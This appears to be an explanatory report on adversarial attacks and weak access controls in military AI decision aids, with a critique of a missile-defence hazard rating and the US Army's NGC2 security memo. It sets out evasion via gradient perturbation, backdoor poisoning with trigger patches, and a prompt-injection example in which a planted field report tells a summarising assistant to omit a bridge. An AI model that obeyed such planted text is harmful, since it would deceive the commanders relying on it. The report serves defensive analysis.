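# Adversarial Inputs and Weak Access Controls in Military AI Decision Aids

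## How military AI decision aids work and how an adversary can reach them

A decision aid is software that processes data and gives a person a picture, a warning, a ranking or a recommendation, but leaves the decision to that person. Armed forces have had such software since the 1970s, when it ran on decision trees that experts built by hand, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Recent aids learn patterns from data instead. Image models pick out tanks, aircraft and soldiers in live sensor feeds, other models analyse radar signals, phone calls and social-media posts, and language models draft the briefing. In the Maven Smart System, the US military's intelligence-analysis platform, AI helps analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets, according to *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026). A battle management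 aid helps a commander match threats to weapons and choose a course of action.

An adversary can try to make a decision aid mislead its user by feeding it misleading input or by breaking into the command-and-control network. This network consists of the linked radios, servers, data stores and applications through which commanders receive information and give orders. Breaking in often makes the deception easier, so it helps to know where in the network an intruder could alter a report.

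### From the sensor to the commander's screen

Suppose a drone films a column of trucks on a road behind the enemy's front line. The enemy's soldiers can interfere without a computer by throwing nets over the trucks, parking decoys beside them or painting a pattern on the roofs. An attacker who takes over the sensor itself can do more. *A Review on C3I Systems' Security* (Ahmad, Dharmadasa and colleagues, 2021), on command, control, communication and intelligence systems, gives the example of proximity sensors on a battlefield. Once an attacker compromises them, the system collects false data and generates wrong commands from it.

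The film then travels over a radio, satellite or mobile-phone link, where someone who controls a relay could alter or delay it. It is saved in a data store with thousands of other reports. Administrators, analysts, contractors and other programs can all reach that store, and so can an intruder with any one of their passwords. Shaza Arif's *Understanding Adversarial AI* (2025), an article in The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence publication, lists sensors, communication links and the places that store and label data as the points an attacker would target. Tampering with the store could also affect the next version of the model, because developers may later train it on the stored data.

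Before the model sees the film, other software cuts it into frames and rescales the pixel values. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a survey from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, point out that a software library tampered with by an attacker could add noise to images or cut off text at this stage. The model then draws a box round each vehicle and labels it, for example as a "military truck". The developers, the supplier of any ready-made model they started from and whoever installs updates can all change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Engineers often compress a model to run on a small computer in the field, and researchers have shown that this conversion can activate a hidden fault.

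Systems differ in how they use the label, but Ahmad and colleagues describe a common pattern. The software extracts the features of the situation from incoming reports, compares the situation with the commander's desired outcome to generate possible plans, and picks one according to the available resources. A wrong label therefore leads to a wrong recommendation that looks just like a sound one. The last step is to display the results on a screen. An intruder who controls the server behind that screen can delete the trucks from the map without changing the sensor, the data or the model.

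Smith and Ingram note that the AI is one component in a larger system of sensors and storage. They also note that attackers may want something other than stolen files. Slowing the aid down, or flooding it with false alarms until its users stop trusting it, may serve them just as well.

### Evasion, poisoning and prompt injection

An adversarial input is data that an attacker has shaped or planted to make an AI system give a wrong or harmful output. The standard definitions come from NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

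Evasion is an attack on a finished model at the time of use. The attacker changes the input so that the model gets it wrong, often while a person would still see it correctly. A crew that fixes a printed pattern to the roof of a truck, so that a detector on a passing drone reports nothing, is practising evasion. The crew must control what the camera sees, which is easy when the truck is theirs. Designing the pattern is the harder part. With full knowledge of the model (researchers call this the white-box case) the attacker can compute a gradient, which shows for every pixel whether brightening it makes the model's answer more or less wrong. The simplest published method takes one small step in the harmful direction everywhere at once:

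x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, L a measure of the model's error and ε the size of the step. An attacker without that knowledge (the black-box case) can send the model trial inputs and observe its answers. NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 inputs. The attacker can also train a substitute model and attack that instead, because attacks that work on the substitute often work on the real model too.

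Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from or the store it retrieves facts from. An attacker might add pictures of tanks to a public image collection, each marked with a small coloured square and labelled "truck". If a defence contractor trains a detector on the collection, the detector may then classify a tank with that square painted on it as a truck. Researchers call the square a trigger and the hidden association a backdoor. The attacker must know or guess which data the developers will use, control part of that data and usually its labels, and later get the trigger in front of the camera.

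In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested how much training data an adversary needs to poison. They collected 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, added a small patch and a false "military truck" label to part of the training set, and trained two common detectors on it. With 20 per cent of the images poisoned, the patch produced the intended mistake at most one time in ten. The highest rate was 39 per cent with 30 per cent poisoned, and 52 per cent with 40 per cent poisoned. By then the model's F1 score on clean images, a combined measure of missed and false detections, had fallen from 94 to about 72, which ordinary acceptance tests would have revealed. The patch may not have caused all the mistakes, because the models often labelled clean images as trucks about as frequently, presumably from having seen so many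 false labels.

That is mildly reassuring, though it covers only one attack and a small set of images. NIST cites work on language models in which poisoning a relatively small portion of the data was enough. The same TNO team also built a detector for poisoned images, which compresses and rebuilds each image, then looks for regions that were rebuilt poorly. It scored 0.94 on the military images, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because it looks for patches, it would be unsuitable for detecting attacks that only falsify labels.

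Prompt injection is an attack on language models. NIST traces it to a basic property of these models, which receive instructions and data through the same channel, so text in a document can act as a command. For example, a headquarters might use an assistant to summarise incoming field reports. The enemy could plant a report with a sentence telling the assistant not to mention a certain bridge, causing the summary to omit it. The attacker has to get text into something the assistant reads, but he does not need access to the training data or parameters. He needs to know little more than that an assistant is reading the reports.

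### Access control as four questions

Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine which people, devices and programs may see or change what, and that record what they do. Most of it comes down to four questions, which come up again in a US Army memo on NGC2, the service's new battlefield network and software platform.

A system verifies a user's identity with credentials such as passwords, cards and certificates. If the check is weak, the software treats an intruder with a stolen login as the officer it belongs to. A false report from the intruder then arrives under a trusted unit's name, and the decision aid gives it as much weight as a real report from that unit.

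Access controls should follow the rule of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access its task needs. Some networks use attribute-based access control, which decides each request from properties such as clearance, role and data label. If every logged-in user can open everything, an attacker who gets into one account can read the training data or change its labels. Smith and Ingram warn that a malicious query can cause a breach when a language model is connected to a database, or to a terminal where it can run commands. The assistant's permissions limit how much harm a successful prompt injection can do.

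Logs show what each user did, but they help only if someone keeps and reviews them. Ahmad and colleagues cite a real flaw in OpenPegasus 2.7, server software that can monitor the health of a system's hardware. It did not record failed login attempts, so an attacker could keep guessing passwords unnoticed. An AI system also needs a record of who changed which training label and when. Without one, defenders cannot tell which part of the training data to discard and may have to distrust all of it.

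Attackers can pass off malicious software as genuine. In late 2022 they uploaded a malicious package to the main public index of Python software under the name "torchtriton", which was also the name of a genuine component of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit. The standard installer gave the public index priority and fetched the false package, which then collected user names and files from developers' machines. Smith and Ingram describe this case and report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that others were still being found a year later. Some of these models ran the attacker's code when the file was loaded. The usual remedies are checksums and digital signatures, which reveal whether a file has changed since its publisher released it. They do not protect against a model that was poisoned before its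 publisher signed it.

### What entry to the network adds

Some attacks on military AI, such as painting an object to mislead the system, require no login. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US Department of Defense, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) distinguish these physical attacks from digital ones, in which the attacker alters pixels or signals after the sensor has recorded them. Much of the academic literature assumes digital attacks. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that a realistic enemy must attack physically, because a digital attack first requires access to the defender's network. Liezenga and colleagues similarly call it improbable that anyone could inject noise into military images, because strict cybersecurity protects the systems.

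Both judgements are sensible, but they depend on strong access controls. If the network is easy to enter, the attacks these researchers set aside become possible again. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, describes strong cyber defence as the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

An intruder can study the model. Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much such knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a simple image classifier on a public collection of small pictures and attacked it five times, varying what the attacker knew. The classifier was right 73 per cent of the time when it was not under attack.

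| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself, with all its parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Knowledge of the model helps an attacker, but the last figure in the table shows that an attacker with none still severely degraded the classifier's performance. The paper cautions that its set-up is simplistic and that results will vary from case to case. The attacks were also digital, so weather and camera angle played no part. Even so, the table suggests that keeping a model secret offers little protection once someone can alter its input freely. For a physical attacker, the main value of having a copy of the model may be the chance to test a pattern before painting it.

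The greater gain from entry is that the intruder may no longer need to fool the model. He can relabel the stored data, replace the model file or edit the output before it reaches the screen. Zhang and colleagues add that an attacker inside the network can subtly manipulate data while keeping his access, and could also do something far more destructive. Whether he would use that access for quiet deception depends on his aims, so a spy would probably choose differently from an army about to attack.

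### Ordinary intrusion against mathematical attack

Smith and Ingram state that, "assuming cyber access", cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones. By mathematical attacks they mean those that compute or estimate gradients, as in the formula above. This claim has gained ground among security researchers.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports a search for adversarial attacks outside the laboratory. The team searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning software detects phishing sites, the fake web pages that steal passwords, and examined pages about which the software had been uncertain. Most were unlike anything in its training data.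 Where attackers had tried to evade detection, they had used decades-old techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring images. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of the field.

Apruzzese and colleagues offer an economic explanation. Attackers choose the method that takes the fewest resources, which is rarely an attack on the model. Three years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about software that detects network intruders, because a real attacker cannot see a deployed model's gradients and outsiders cannot query it. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners and found that research often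 assumes attackers have more information than they really would, although every type of attack in the study applied somewhere in practice.

The economic argument applies well to war, but the evidence applies less well because it comes from criminals who want money quickly, whereas a state may spend years and a large budget on attacking a single air-defence system. Armed forces also seldom report their failures to public databases, so an absence of cases there means little. On their closing slide, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

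Where the network is well defended, getting in may be the hardest step of all, and an adversarial pattern may then be the easier route. Gradient attacks are impractical without a view of the model and the ability to query it, but an attacker who gets in gains both. An attacker who stays outside the network can also use older methods of hiding, which Zhang and colleagues found are often cheaper and more effective than adversarial patterns. A commander should probably worry most about stolen passwords and good camouflage, and somewhat less about adversarial patterns.

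### Risk, and the person who approves the output

Risk combines the likelihood of an attack with the harm it would do if it succeeded. The research on real attackers addresses only likelihood. A rare attack is a small risk for an aid that sorts spare parts but may be a large one for an aid that warns of incoming missiles. Liezenga and colleagues likewise thought that their weak poisoning attack could cause trouble in operations even at a success rate of about 17 per cent, the lowest they recorded for the older of their two detectors.

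Requiring a person to approve each output, the usual answer to concerns about model error, can keep some of the machine's mistakes from becoming the commander's. An evasion pattern that defeats a model often does not fool a person, and an analyst who looks at the original footage will see a truck with an odd roof. But in the scenario that Zhang and colleagues constructed, there is too much footage for people to watch, and the reviewers see only positive detections, so they never see a truck that the model misses. An enemy could also set out enough decoys to overwhelm the reviewers with false alarms until they are forced to ignore the system. RAND did not test that tactic, but it requires no knowledge of AI.

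Reviewers also make predictable errors. Wood and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends, and framing effects, in which the way options are presented influences which one people choose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people who are formally in control often defer to flawed recommendations, especially under great time pressure or when it is unclear whether they have the authority to intervene. If an intruder has altered the stored data, even an officer who carefully checks the recommendation against the database will find that the two agree.

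More time and a separate source of information would help with most of these problems. Arif recommends using independent types of sensor, so that an attack on one channel does not disable the whole system, and counts a human in the loop among the most effective safeguards. She also concedes that careful human checking reduces the speed for which armies buy these aids. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

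## A hazard rating of AI aids for air and missile defence

Developers can rate dangers like these before they build an aid. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) did this in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, which covers AI battle management aids that would help crews defend against missiles, aircraft and drones. The five researchers wrote the study for their master's degrees at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. Two worked for the US Missile Defense Agency, two worked for the US Army, and one was a Marine Corps pilot. A poster by Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021), *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, lists the study as part of a larger project at the school, sponsored by the US Navy's weapons centre at China Lake.

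The team rated network attacks, weak access controls, insiders and corrupt data on one scale and gave reasons for most of its judgements, so readers can check them. Some of the ratings depend on a single debatable assumption.

### Four steps of an engagement

The team began with a model of an engagement that is not tied to any one weapon. In the first step, "sense", sensors detect, track and identify a threat. In the second, "communicate", the AI and the crew use this information to develop a course of action. The system then engages the threat by selecting a launcher, sending the command and firing an interceptor. The last step, kill assessment, establishes whether the interceptor hit. If it missed, the sequence starts again. The model allows for full automation, but the team focused on aids that advise a crew.

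For these four steps, the team listed 30 safety concerns and marked each with its possible causes: a fault in operation, an error in the AI's programming, a misunderstanding between crew and machine, or an attack by an adversary. It marked attack as a possible cause of only five: losing track of a threat, mistaking a friendly object for a threat, a wrong engagement command, the launch of the wrong interceptor, and a person, possibly an insider working for the enemy, disregarding the recommended command.

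None of the five belongs to the step where the aid forms its recommendation, or to the kill assessment. This is a gap, because an intruder who can edit stored data could change the order in which the aid ranks incoming missiles, or make a miss look like a hit so that the crew stops firing. The team is concerned about poor ranking and false hits, but attributes them to accidents and errors.

It then listed ten hazards common to all computer systems: natural disaster, power loss, network attack, component failure, corrupt or incorrect data, user error, an out-of-date system, insider threat, weak access controls and encryption failure. For each it noted the effect on the AI. A network attack or corrupt data makes the AI untrustworthy, for instance, and weak access controls raise the risk of both corruption and attack. Under user error, the team expected an AI aid to become more valuable when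 its users lack training, because it can fill in for them. That may be true in normal operation, but a poorly trained user is also the least likely to notice that someone has tampered with a recommendation.

### Three scenarios

In the first scenario, a long-range missile, probably with a nuclear warhead, is heading for the United States, and the AI recommends a response that differs from the crew's procedures. The crew may lose time deciding which to trust. In the third scenario, bombers and the cruise missiles they have launched are attacking an airfield. An AI at the strategic level recommends dealing with the bombers, but the aid at the airfield prioritises the missiles, and neither can handle the disagreement.

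The main remedy for the missile scenario is to program the AI with the same up-to-date procedures that the crew follows, so that the two agree more often. This would save time, but it could also remove a useful warning when an enemy may be inside the network. A disagreement between an aid and its crew, or between two aids, can be the first sign that someone has altered an aid. Designers who remove these disagreements should probably keep some independent source whose output can still be compared with the aid's.

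The second scenario, the most relevant to deception, concerns a destroyer in contested waters. The ship's aid has encountered several drone swarms, all harmless and probably there to watch the ship. A much smaller swarm then approaches. Based on the earlier encounters, the aid does not identify a threat or recommend a response, and the drones attack.

Cruz and colleagues point out that an enemy could cause this deliberately by sending small, harmless swarms past the ship until the aid had learned to classify them as non-hostile, and then sending an armed swarm of similar size and behaviour. This is a form of poisoning that doesn't require breaking into a computer. In the TNO experiment with truck and tank images, the attacker had to plant false labels, whereas here the defenders supply the labels, all of which are correct at the time. Digital signatures and searches for altered images would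 therefore not detect the attack.

The trick works only if the aid learns from its encounters, either at sea or when developers retrain it on the ship's records. The team did not test it on a model, so the study does not show how many swarms it would take. The TNO attack needed a large share of the training images, but an enemy may supply most of the drone swarms a ship meets.

The team proposes better algorithms, studies of how friendly and enemy forces behave, and updates at least once a month. Updates help if analysts first ask why the enemy keeps sending drones that do nothing. If developers simply add the ship's records to the training data, the updates would spread the deception to the rest of the fleet. Even with better data, an aid may be unable to tell an armed drone from an unarmed one until the attack begins. A safer aid might report how many drones are coming and how close they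 are, without declaring them harmless.

Access control matters even here, because an intruder who could edit the labels would not need to send any drones before the day of the attack.

### How the team set its ratings

The team used fault trees to find how each scenario could go wrong. It started from a mishap, such as drones hitting the destroyer, then asked which hazards could lead to it and which failures could produce each hazard. The approach comes from MIL-STD-882E, the US military's safety standard (Department of Defense, *System Safety*, 2012). The three trees yielded 29 distinct failure modes. The team listed an adversary's attack as a cause of two of them: a leak of training data to the enemy and outdated data on enemy forces.

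Each hazard and failure mode then received one of five levels of likelihood, from low to high, and one of five levels of impact, from negligible to critical. A risk matrix turns each pair into a rating. The team's explanations cover 18 of the 25 possible pairs, which is enough to show how its matrix works:

| Likelihood | Negligible | Minor | Moderate | Serious | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
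| High | – | Moderate | – | High | High |
| Medium high | Low | – | Moderate | High | High |
| Medium | – | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Medium low | – | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Low | – | – | Low | Low | Moderate |

The team based the levels on its members' experience, mainly with the Risk Management Framework, the process for approving US defence systems. It called the risks "unquantifiable" because the aids were hypothetical, and recommended numerical analysis once real aids existed.

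Four of the ten common hazards bear directly on deception and access:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Impact | Rating | Mitigations | Life-cycle phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack | Medium low | Critical | Moderate | Firewalls, no internet connection, approved programs only, log audits, physical access limits | System development; operations |
| Weak access controls | Medium | Moderate | Moderate | Department of Defense access standards, physical protection | Concept; technology development; production; operations |
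| Insider threat | Medium | Critical | High | Vetting, signed rules of use, limited privileges, approved programs only, audits | Concept; system development; production; operations |
| Corrupt or incorrect data | Medium high | Critical | High | Backups, audits, tests of updates before installation | Operations |

The team rated the likelihood of a network attack medium low because most such aids connect only to tactical systems within their own boundary, not to the internet. It rated the impact critical because an enemy who got in could control the countermeasures and read critical data. An insider is dangerous because he already has access. The team based its likelihood rating for weak access controls on the Department of Defense's requirement that its systems limit privileges, manage accounts and protect physical access. It did not explain why the impact would be moderate.

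Bad data has a high likelihood rating because data go out of date when nobody updates them, not because an enemy might corrupt them deliberately. This may be why all the mitigations for that hazard fall in the operations phase, although much poisoning happens earlier, while developers are collecting training data. A backup made after the poisoning is also little help.

Component failure and user error came out as Moderate, and the remaining four hazards as Low.

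### How much one judgement matters

If the likelihood of a network attack rises one step, from medium low to medium, the hazard falls in the same cell as the insider threat and becomes High. The rating therefore depends on how much protection a closed network gives.

Isolation gives some protection, because an attacker on the other side of the world cannot try passwords on a system he cannot reach. But software updates, ready-made models, maintenance laptops and other tactical systems all cross the boundary, and an aid for missile defence has to exchange data with many radars and launchers. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a report for the 2025 fiscal year by the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, covers the real network that such an aid would join. It lists cyber-attack among the system's five main challenges. Testers had probed individual parts, including a long-range radar and the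 command-and-control software that appears in the study's missile scenario. But the system as a whole has "an extensive cyber-attack surface" that nobody has rigorously tested under realistic conditions. Delays to other tests, unavailable equipment and parts that the Missile Defense Agency judged untestable have held that work back.

The test office's report gives little reason for confidence in "medium low", although the office was not assessing AI and an untested system is not necessarily weak. Until someone runs the tests, "medium" is probably the more prudent choice, which makes the risk High.

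Weak access controls would fall in the same cell if their impact were rated critical, two steps above the team's rating. A good argument for the higher rating is that the team called the insider threat critical because an insider has access to the system, and weak access controls give an outsider the same access. The argument for a moderate impact is that many weaknesses expose nothing important, and that other defences, such as a list of approved programs, may stop an intruder before he reaches the aid. That would fairly describe the typical weakness, but the worst plausible case seems a better guide for an aid that helps decide when to launch interceptors. The team appears to have rated the other three hazards by their worst plausible case.

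The two hazards rated High are corrupt data and the insider threat. Lowering either the likelihood or the impact by one step would reduce the insider threat to Moderate but leave corrupt data at High.

Two of the likelihoods also have a problem that a small adjustment would not fix. The team rated weak access controls as less likely because the department has access rules, which assumes that people follow them. Yet it rated the likelihood of poor training as medium high because people do not always follow training rules. The US Army's later memo on NGC2 shows that access rules can go unmet too. Similarly, the team used the lack of an internet connection both as the reason for rating the likelihood of a network attack as low and as a mitigation against such an attack. MIL-STD-882E separates the initial risk, which is assessed first and kept as a fixed baseline, from the target risk that a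 programme hopes to reach through its mitigations. A rating that mixes the two cannot show how much any mitigation achieves.

### Hazards that make each other worse

The team wrote that weak access controls lead to an "escalated risk" of corruption and attack, but then rated each hazard as if it stood alone. A little arithmetic shows what this leaves out. The chance of a successful attack is

P(attack) = P(weak) × P(attack | weak) + P(sound) × P(attack | sound)

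where "weak" and "sound" describe the access controls, and the upright bar means "given". Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all systems have weak controls, and that an attacker succeeds against 40 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. The overall chance is 25 per cent. If better account management reduces the share of weak systems to one in ten, the chance falls to 13 per cent.

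So fixing access controls would nearly halve a risk with critical impact. The team's table lists the whole benefit under a hazard with moderate impact, so a programme manager who can fund only one improvement might choose a different one. The rating for encryption failure has the same problem. The team noted that encryption failure raises the risk of attack, but rated its impact as minor because most systems try to encrypt again.

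The hazards are also linked because the likelihood of each attack depends partly on how well the defenders have dealt with the others. MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional harm. A better firewall does not change the likelihood of an accidental power cut, but it might change the likelihood of bribery, because an enemy who finds the network closed can turn to an insider or to decoy drones.

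### Averages and slips

The team gave each scenario an overall rating by averaging the ratings of its failure modes. It rated the missile scenario Moderate and the ship and airfield scenarios High. The study does not show the calculation. Counting Low as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3 gives averages of about 2.1 for the missile, 2.2 for the ship and 2.6 for the airfield. The missile and ship averages are almost equal and both are closer to Moderate than to High, yet the two scenarios received different labels. Multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5, gives averages of 12.1, 12.3 and 17.1, so the missile and ship scenarios are again almost equal.

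Averaging is a poor way to combine dangers. If developers discovered another unlikely way for the aid to fail, the average would go down even though the aid would be no safer. The missile scenario involves an incoming nuclear warhead and has six failure modes rated High in the text, more than either of the other scenarios, but its many Low ratings pull the average down.

Some entries also contradict each other. The team rates the AI's failure to handle a misfire as High in the text (medium high likelihood, critical impact) but Moderate in the summary tables. The failure to provide a timely recommendation is Low in the text but appears in both the Low and the High summary lists. In the final chapter, the team rates the probability of a conflict between strategic and tactical aids as low and, shortly afterwards, as medium high. These look like ordinary editing mistakes in a long student project,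 but the team meant developers to set priorities from the summary lists, and anyone who worked only from the High list would leave out misfires.

### Criticism and defence of risk matrices

Even a perfectly consistent matrix has weaknesses. The best-known criticism is Tony Cox's article *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, which Talbot (2018) summarises in four points. Matrices can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and they can give very different risks the same label. They sometimes rate the smaller of two risks higher. Their categories are a poor basis for dividing a budget. Finally, nobody can objectively sort uncertain consequences into severity levels. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that many people believe the colours in a matrix reflect an underlying numerical ranking,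 and that Cox's theorem concerns when that belief is justified.

The study's own matrix can illustrate the problem. Suppose each level of likelihood covers a fifth of the range from 0 to 100 per cent, and each level of impact covers a fifth of a scale of losses from 0 to 100. A hazard with a likelihood of 39 per cent (medium low) and a loss of 100 (critical) has an expected loss of 39 and rates as Moderate. A hazard with a likelihood of 41 per cent (medium) and a loss of 82 (critical) has a lower expected loss, about 34, but rates as High. The study's network attack and insider threat fall in these two cells. The Moderate label also covers expected losses from about 8 (medium likelihood, minor impact) to nearly 48 (medium likelihood, serious impact).

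Cox found that risk matrices do worst when frequent events are mild and rare ones are severe, and that they can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. This pattern is common in defence. User error and network attack are both rated Moderate in the study, user error because it is very frequent but does little harm, and network attack because it is unlikely but could give the enemy control of the countermeasures.

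Sugarman and Glazewski, instructors at the Air Force Institute of Technology, recommend in *DoD Risk Management Deficiencies… And How to Fix Them* that programmes express uncertainty as ranges with a level of confidence instead of using ordinal scores and red, yellow and green. With this approach, the study would give the likelihood of a network attack as between medium low and medium high, and its rating as Moderate to High. Readers would then see that the rating depends on something nobody has measured.

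People usually defend risk matrices on practical grounds. In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) acknowledges that they are easy to use and intuitively appealing, and that people often defend them as the only approach available. Under MIL-STD-882E, numerical data are generally preferable, but verbal levels are "necessary and appropriate" where there are no such data. Talbot also defends matrices but concedes that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings with them.

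This defence is strongest early in design, when there is nothing to measure and changes are still easy to make. Cruz and colleagues expected that most of the risks they identified could be dealt with before deployment, and that those left until afterwards would take substantial work. To produce a rough rating at that stage, a team has to list the hazards, write down its assumptions and assign each mitigation to a phase. The assumption about internet connections can be challenged only because the team wrote it down. The rating becomes a problem if a label from the concept phase is still used in the decision to put the system into service.

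MIL-STD-882E also contains two tools that would have strengthened the study. One ranks mitigations from most to least effective: removing the hazard through design, design changes that reduce the risk, protective devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training. Where a mishap could kill or cause severe injury, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. Keeping an aid off the internet is a design choice, so it ranks high. Vetting and signed rules of use rank at the bottom, and an instruction to follow the department's access standards is hardly better until engineers build those standards into the software.

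The other is a separate method for software. The standard requires developers to consider severity together with the degree of control the software has. Severity and probability alone are not enough, because past data are a poor guide to how often a particular program will fail. An aid whose warnings require the crew to act at once, with no independent check, would probably count as semi-autonomous, the second of five levels. If its failure could kill people, it falls into the most demanding class. The programme must then analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code and carry out in-depth safety tests, or else record the risk as High. Several independent backups would move the aid to a less demanding class that does not require code analysis.

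This approach helps with security because nobody has to guess how likely an attack is. But reading the code reveals little about a model whose behaviour depends on learned parameters, so the assessment must rely mostly on tests. AcqNotes, an unofficial guide to US defence procurement, includes AI among the hazards that programmes must assess under the standard. There was still no settled way to do this when the students wrote. *Weapons Systems Safety when Deploying AI Technology* (2021), a project summary from the same school, calls for guidance on the likelihood of unwanted events in weapons systems that use AI.

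Testers may now be able to measure some of the missing numbers, because a prototype of such an aid exists. OptTek's *MDA*, a contractor's description of its own work, presents a missile defence prototype that predicts how likely each weapon is to destroy each target and recommends which to fire. The prototype learned from simulated battles. Testers could corrupt some of that training data, or give an account more access than it needs, and count how often the recommendations go wrong. Those counts would replace guesses about whether an attack would succeed, but whether an enemy will attempt one would still be a guess.

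## The US Army memo on its new command-and-control platform

Cruz and colleagues had no real decision aid to examine when they rated weak access controls in 2021, and they assumed that the Department of Defense's access rules would keep such weaknesses fairly rare. On 5 September 2025, an Army official described an early version of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) on which any authorised user could open everything. NGC2 is the network and software on which the Army plans to run its battlefield applications and AI.

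### Four layers and one store of data

The Army's older command systems each handled a single function, such as artillery, logistics or airspace. NGC2 replaces them with unified data for all functions and lets everyone from a soldier to a corps headquarters run applications and AI, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes four layers:

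| Layer | Purpose | Funds requested for fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Gives users their tools, including a shared map of the battlefield | $215 million |
| Data | Supplies every application from a common source | $140 million |
| Infrastructure | Provides storage and computing, with or without a cloud connection | $1,211 million |
| Transport | Moves information between users by radio and satellite | $1,742 million |

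AI enters mainly through the top two layers. GAO lists AI and machine-learning services among the ways the data layer will share tactical information. The Washington Times (2025) reported from the test site in Colorado that Lattice Mesh, a product from the software company Anduril, helps to prioritise and filter data from across the battlefield. Some applications also use AI. *The US Army says it's now getting soldiers next-day fixes* mentions models for identifying targets among the features the Army added between exercises. For instance, a model might identify a tank in drone footage and add its position to the data layer, where an artillery application and a route planner would both find it.

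With the shared data layer, staff no longer copy positions by hand from one system to another, and a correction reaches every application at once, but so does a false entry. With separate systems, an artillery officer and an airspace officer might notice that their maps disagreed. If both maps come from one record, they will agree even when the record is wrong. Every decision aid on the platform depends on the data layer, which takes only about 4 per cent of the money in the table. This small share doesn't imply neglect, since radios and satellite terminals cost more than software.

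The Army tested two prototypes. Anduril led one team at the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado under a contract worth about $100 million, with partners including Microsoft and the data-analytics firm Palantir. Lockheed Martin led the other team at the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. The 2025 memo and the replies to it concern the Anduril team's work.

### What the memo contained

Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed the memo. He was also the prototype's authorising official, the person who accepts a system's remaining risk and allows it to operate. The trade publication Breaking Defense obtained the memo and first reported on it on 1 October 2025. Pomerleau's article, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, quotes Chiulli as finding "critical deficiencies" in basic security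 controls and an apparent "rush" to add capabilities without oversight.

The details come mostly from Reuters. Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, reports three faults:

- Any authorised user could reach all applications and data, regardless of clearance or need.
- The platform did not log what users did.
- It hosted applications from outside companies that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

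Chiulli found that the Army could not determine what NGC2 users were allowed to open, what they had done, or whether the software was safe. Access control also has to establish who a user is, but the published extracts do not cover how well the platform checked identities.

In the figures for the applications, "requiring assessment" probably means that a scanning tool had flagged something and nobody had yet looked into it. Such tools raise many false alarms, and some genuine flaws are in code that never runs. The three applications may therefore have had hundreds of serious flaws between them or only a handful. This uncertainty was itself a problem because soldiers already had the platform.

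### Why the rating was "very high risk"

Chiulli based the rating on the likelihood that an adversary would gain "persistent undetectable access". The three faults together explain how this could happen. An intruder could get in through a flaw in an unassessed application and, because access is open, move from there to everything else. The intruder could then stay, because without logs nobody would notice.

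Each fault would matter less without the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform hosts 40 applications and that each has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that an enemy finds and can use. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one way in is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

With a 5 per cent chance for each application, the result is 87 per cent. Where every account can open everything, a single bad application may expose the whole platform. Least privilege does not change the 33 per cent, but it limits an intruder who breaks into a weather application mostly to weather data.

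The security gaps mattered even though the platform was a prototype on a training range. Early versions of software often lack controls that developers add later, and security assessments are meant to find such gaps. But soldiers in Colorado had already fired 26 live howitzer missions with the new software, according to a 30 September article on Anduril's website that Stone quotes. Chiulli also warned that users could misuse classified information, and losing it from a prototype is as damaging as losing it from a finished product.

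GAO reports that the Army considered both prototypes to have low *technical* risk. This does not contradict Chiulli, because technical risk is the chance that a product cannot be built or will not work, and the Army saw Anduril's prototype as a continuation of earlier work. A programme can have low technical risk and still have an insecure network, which someone who reads only the word "low" in a briefing could miss.

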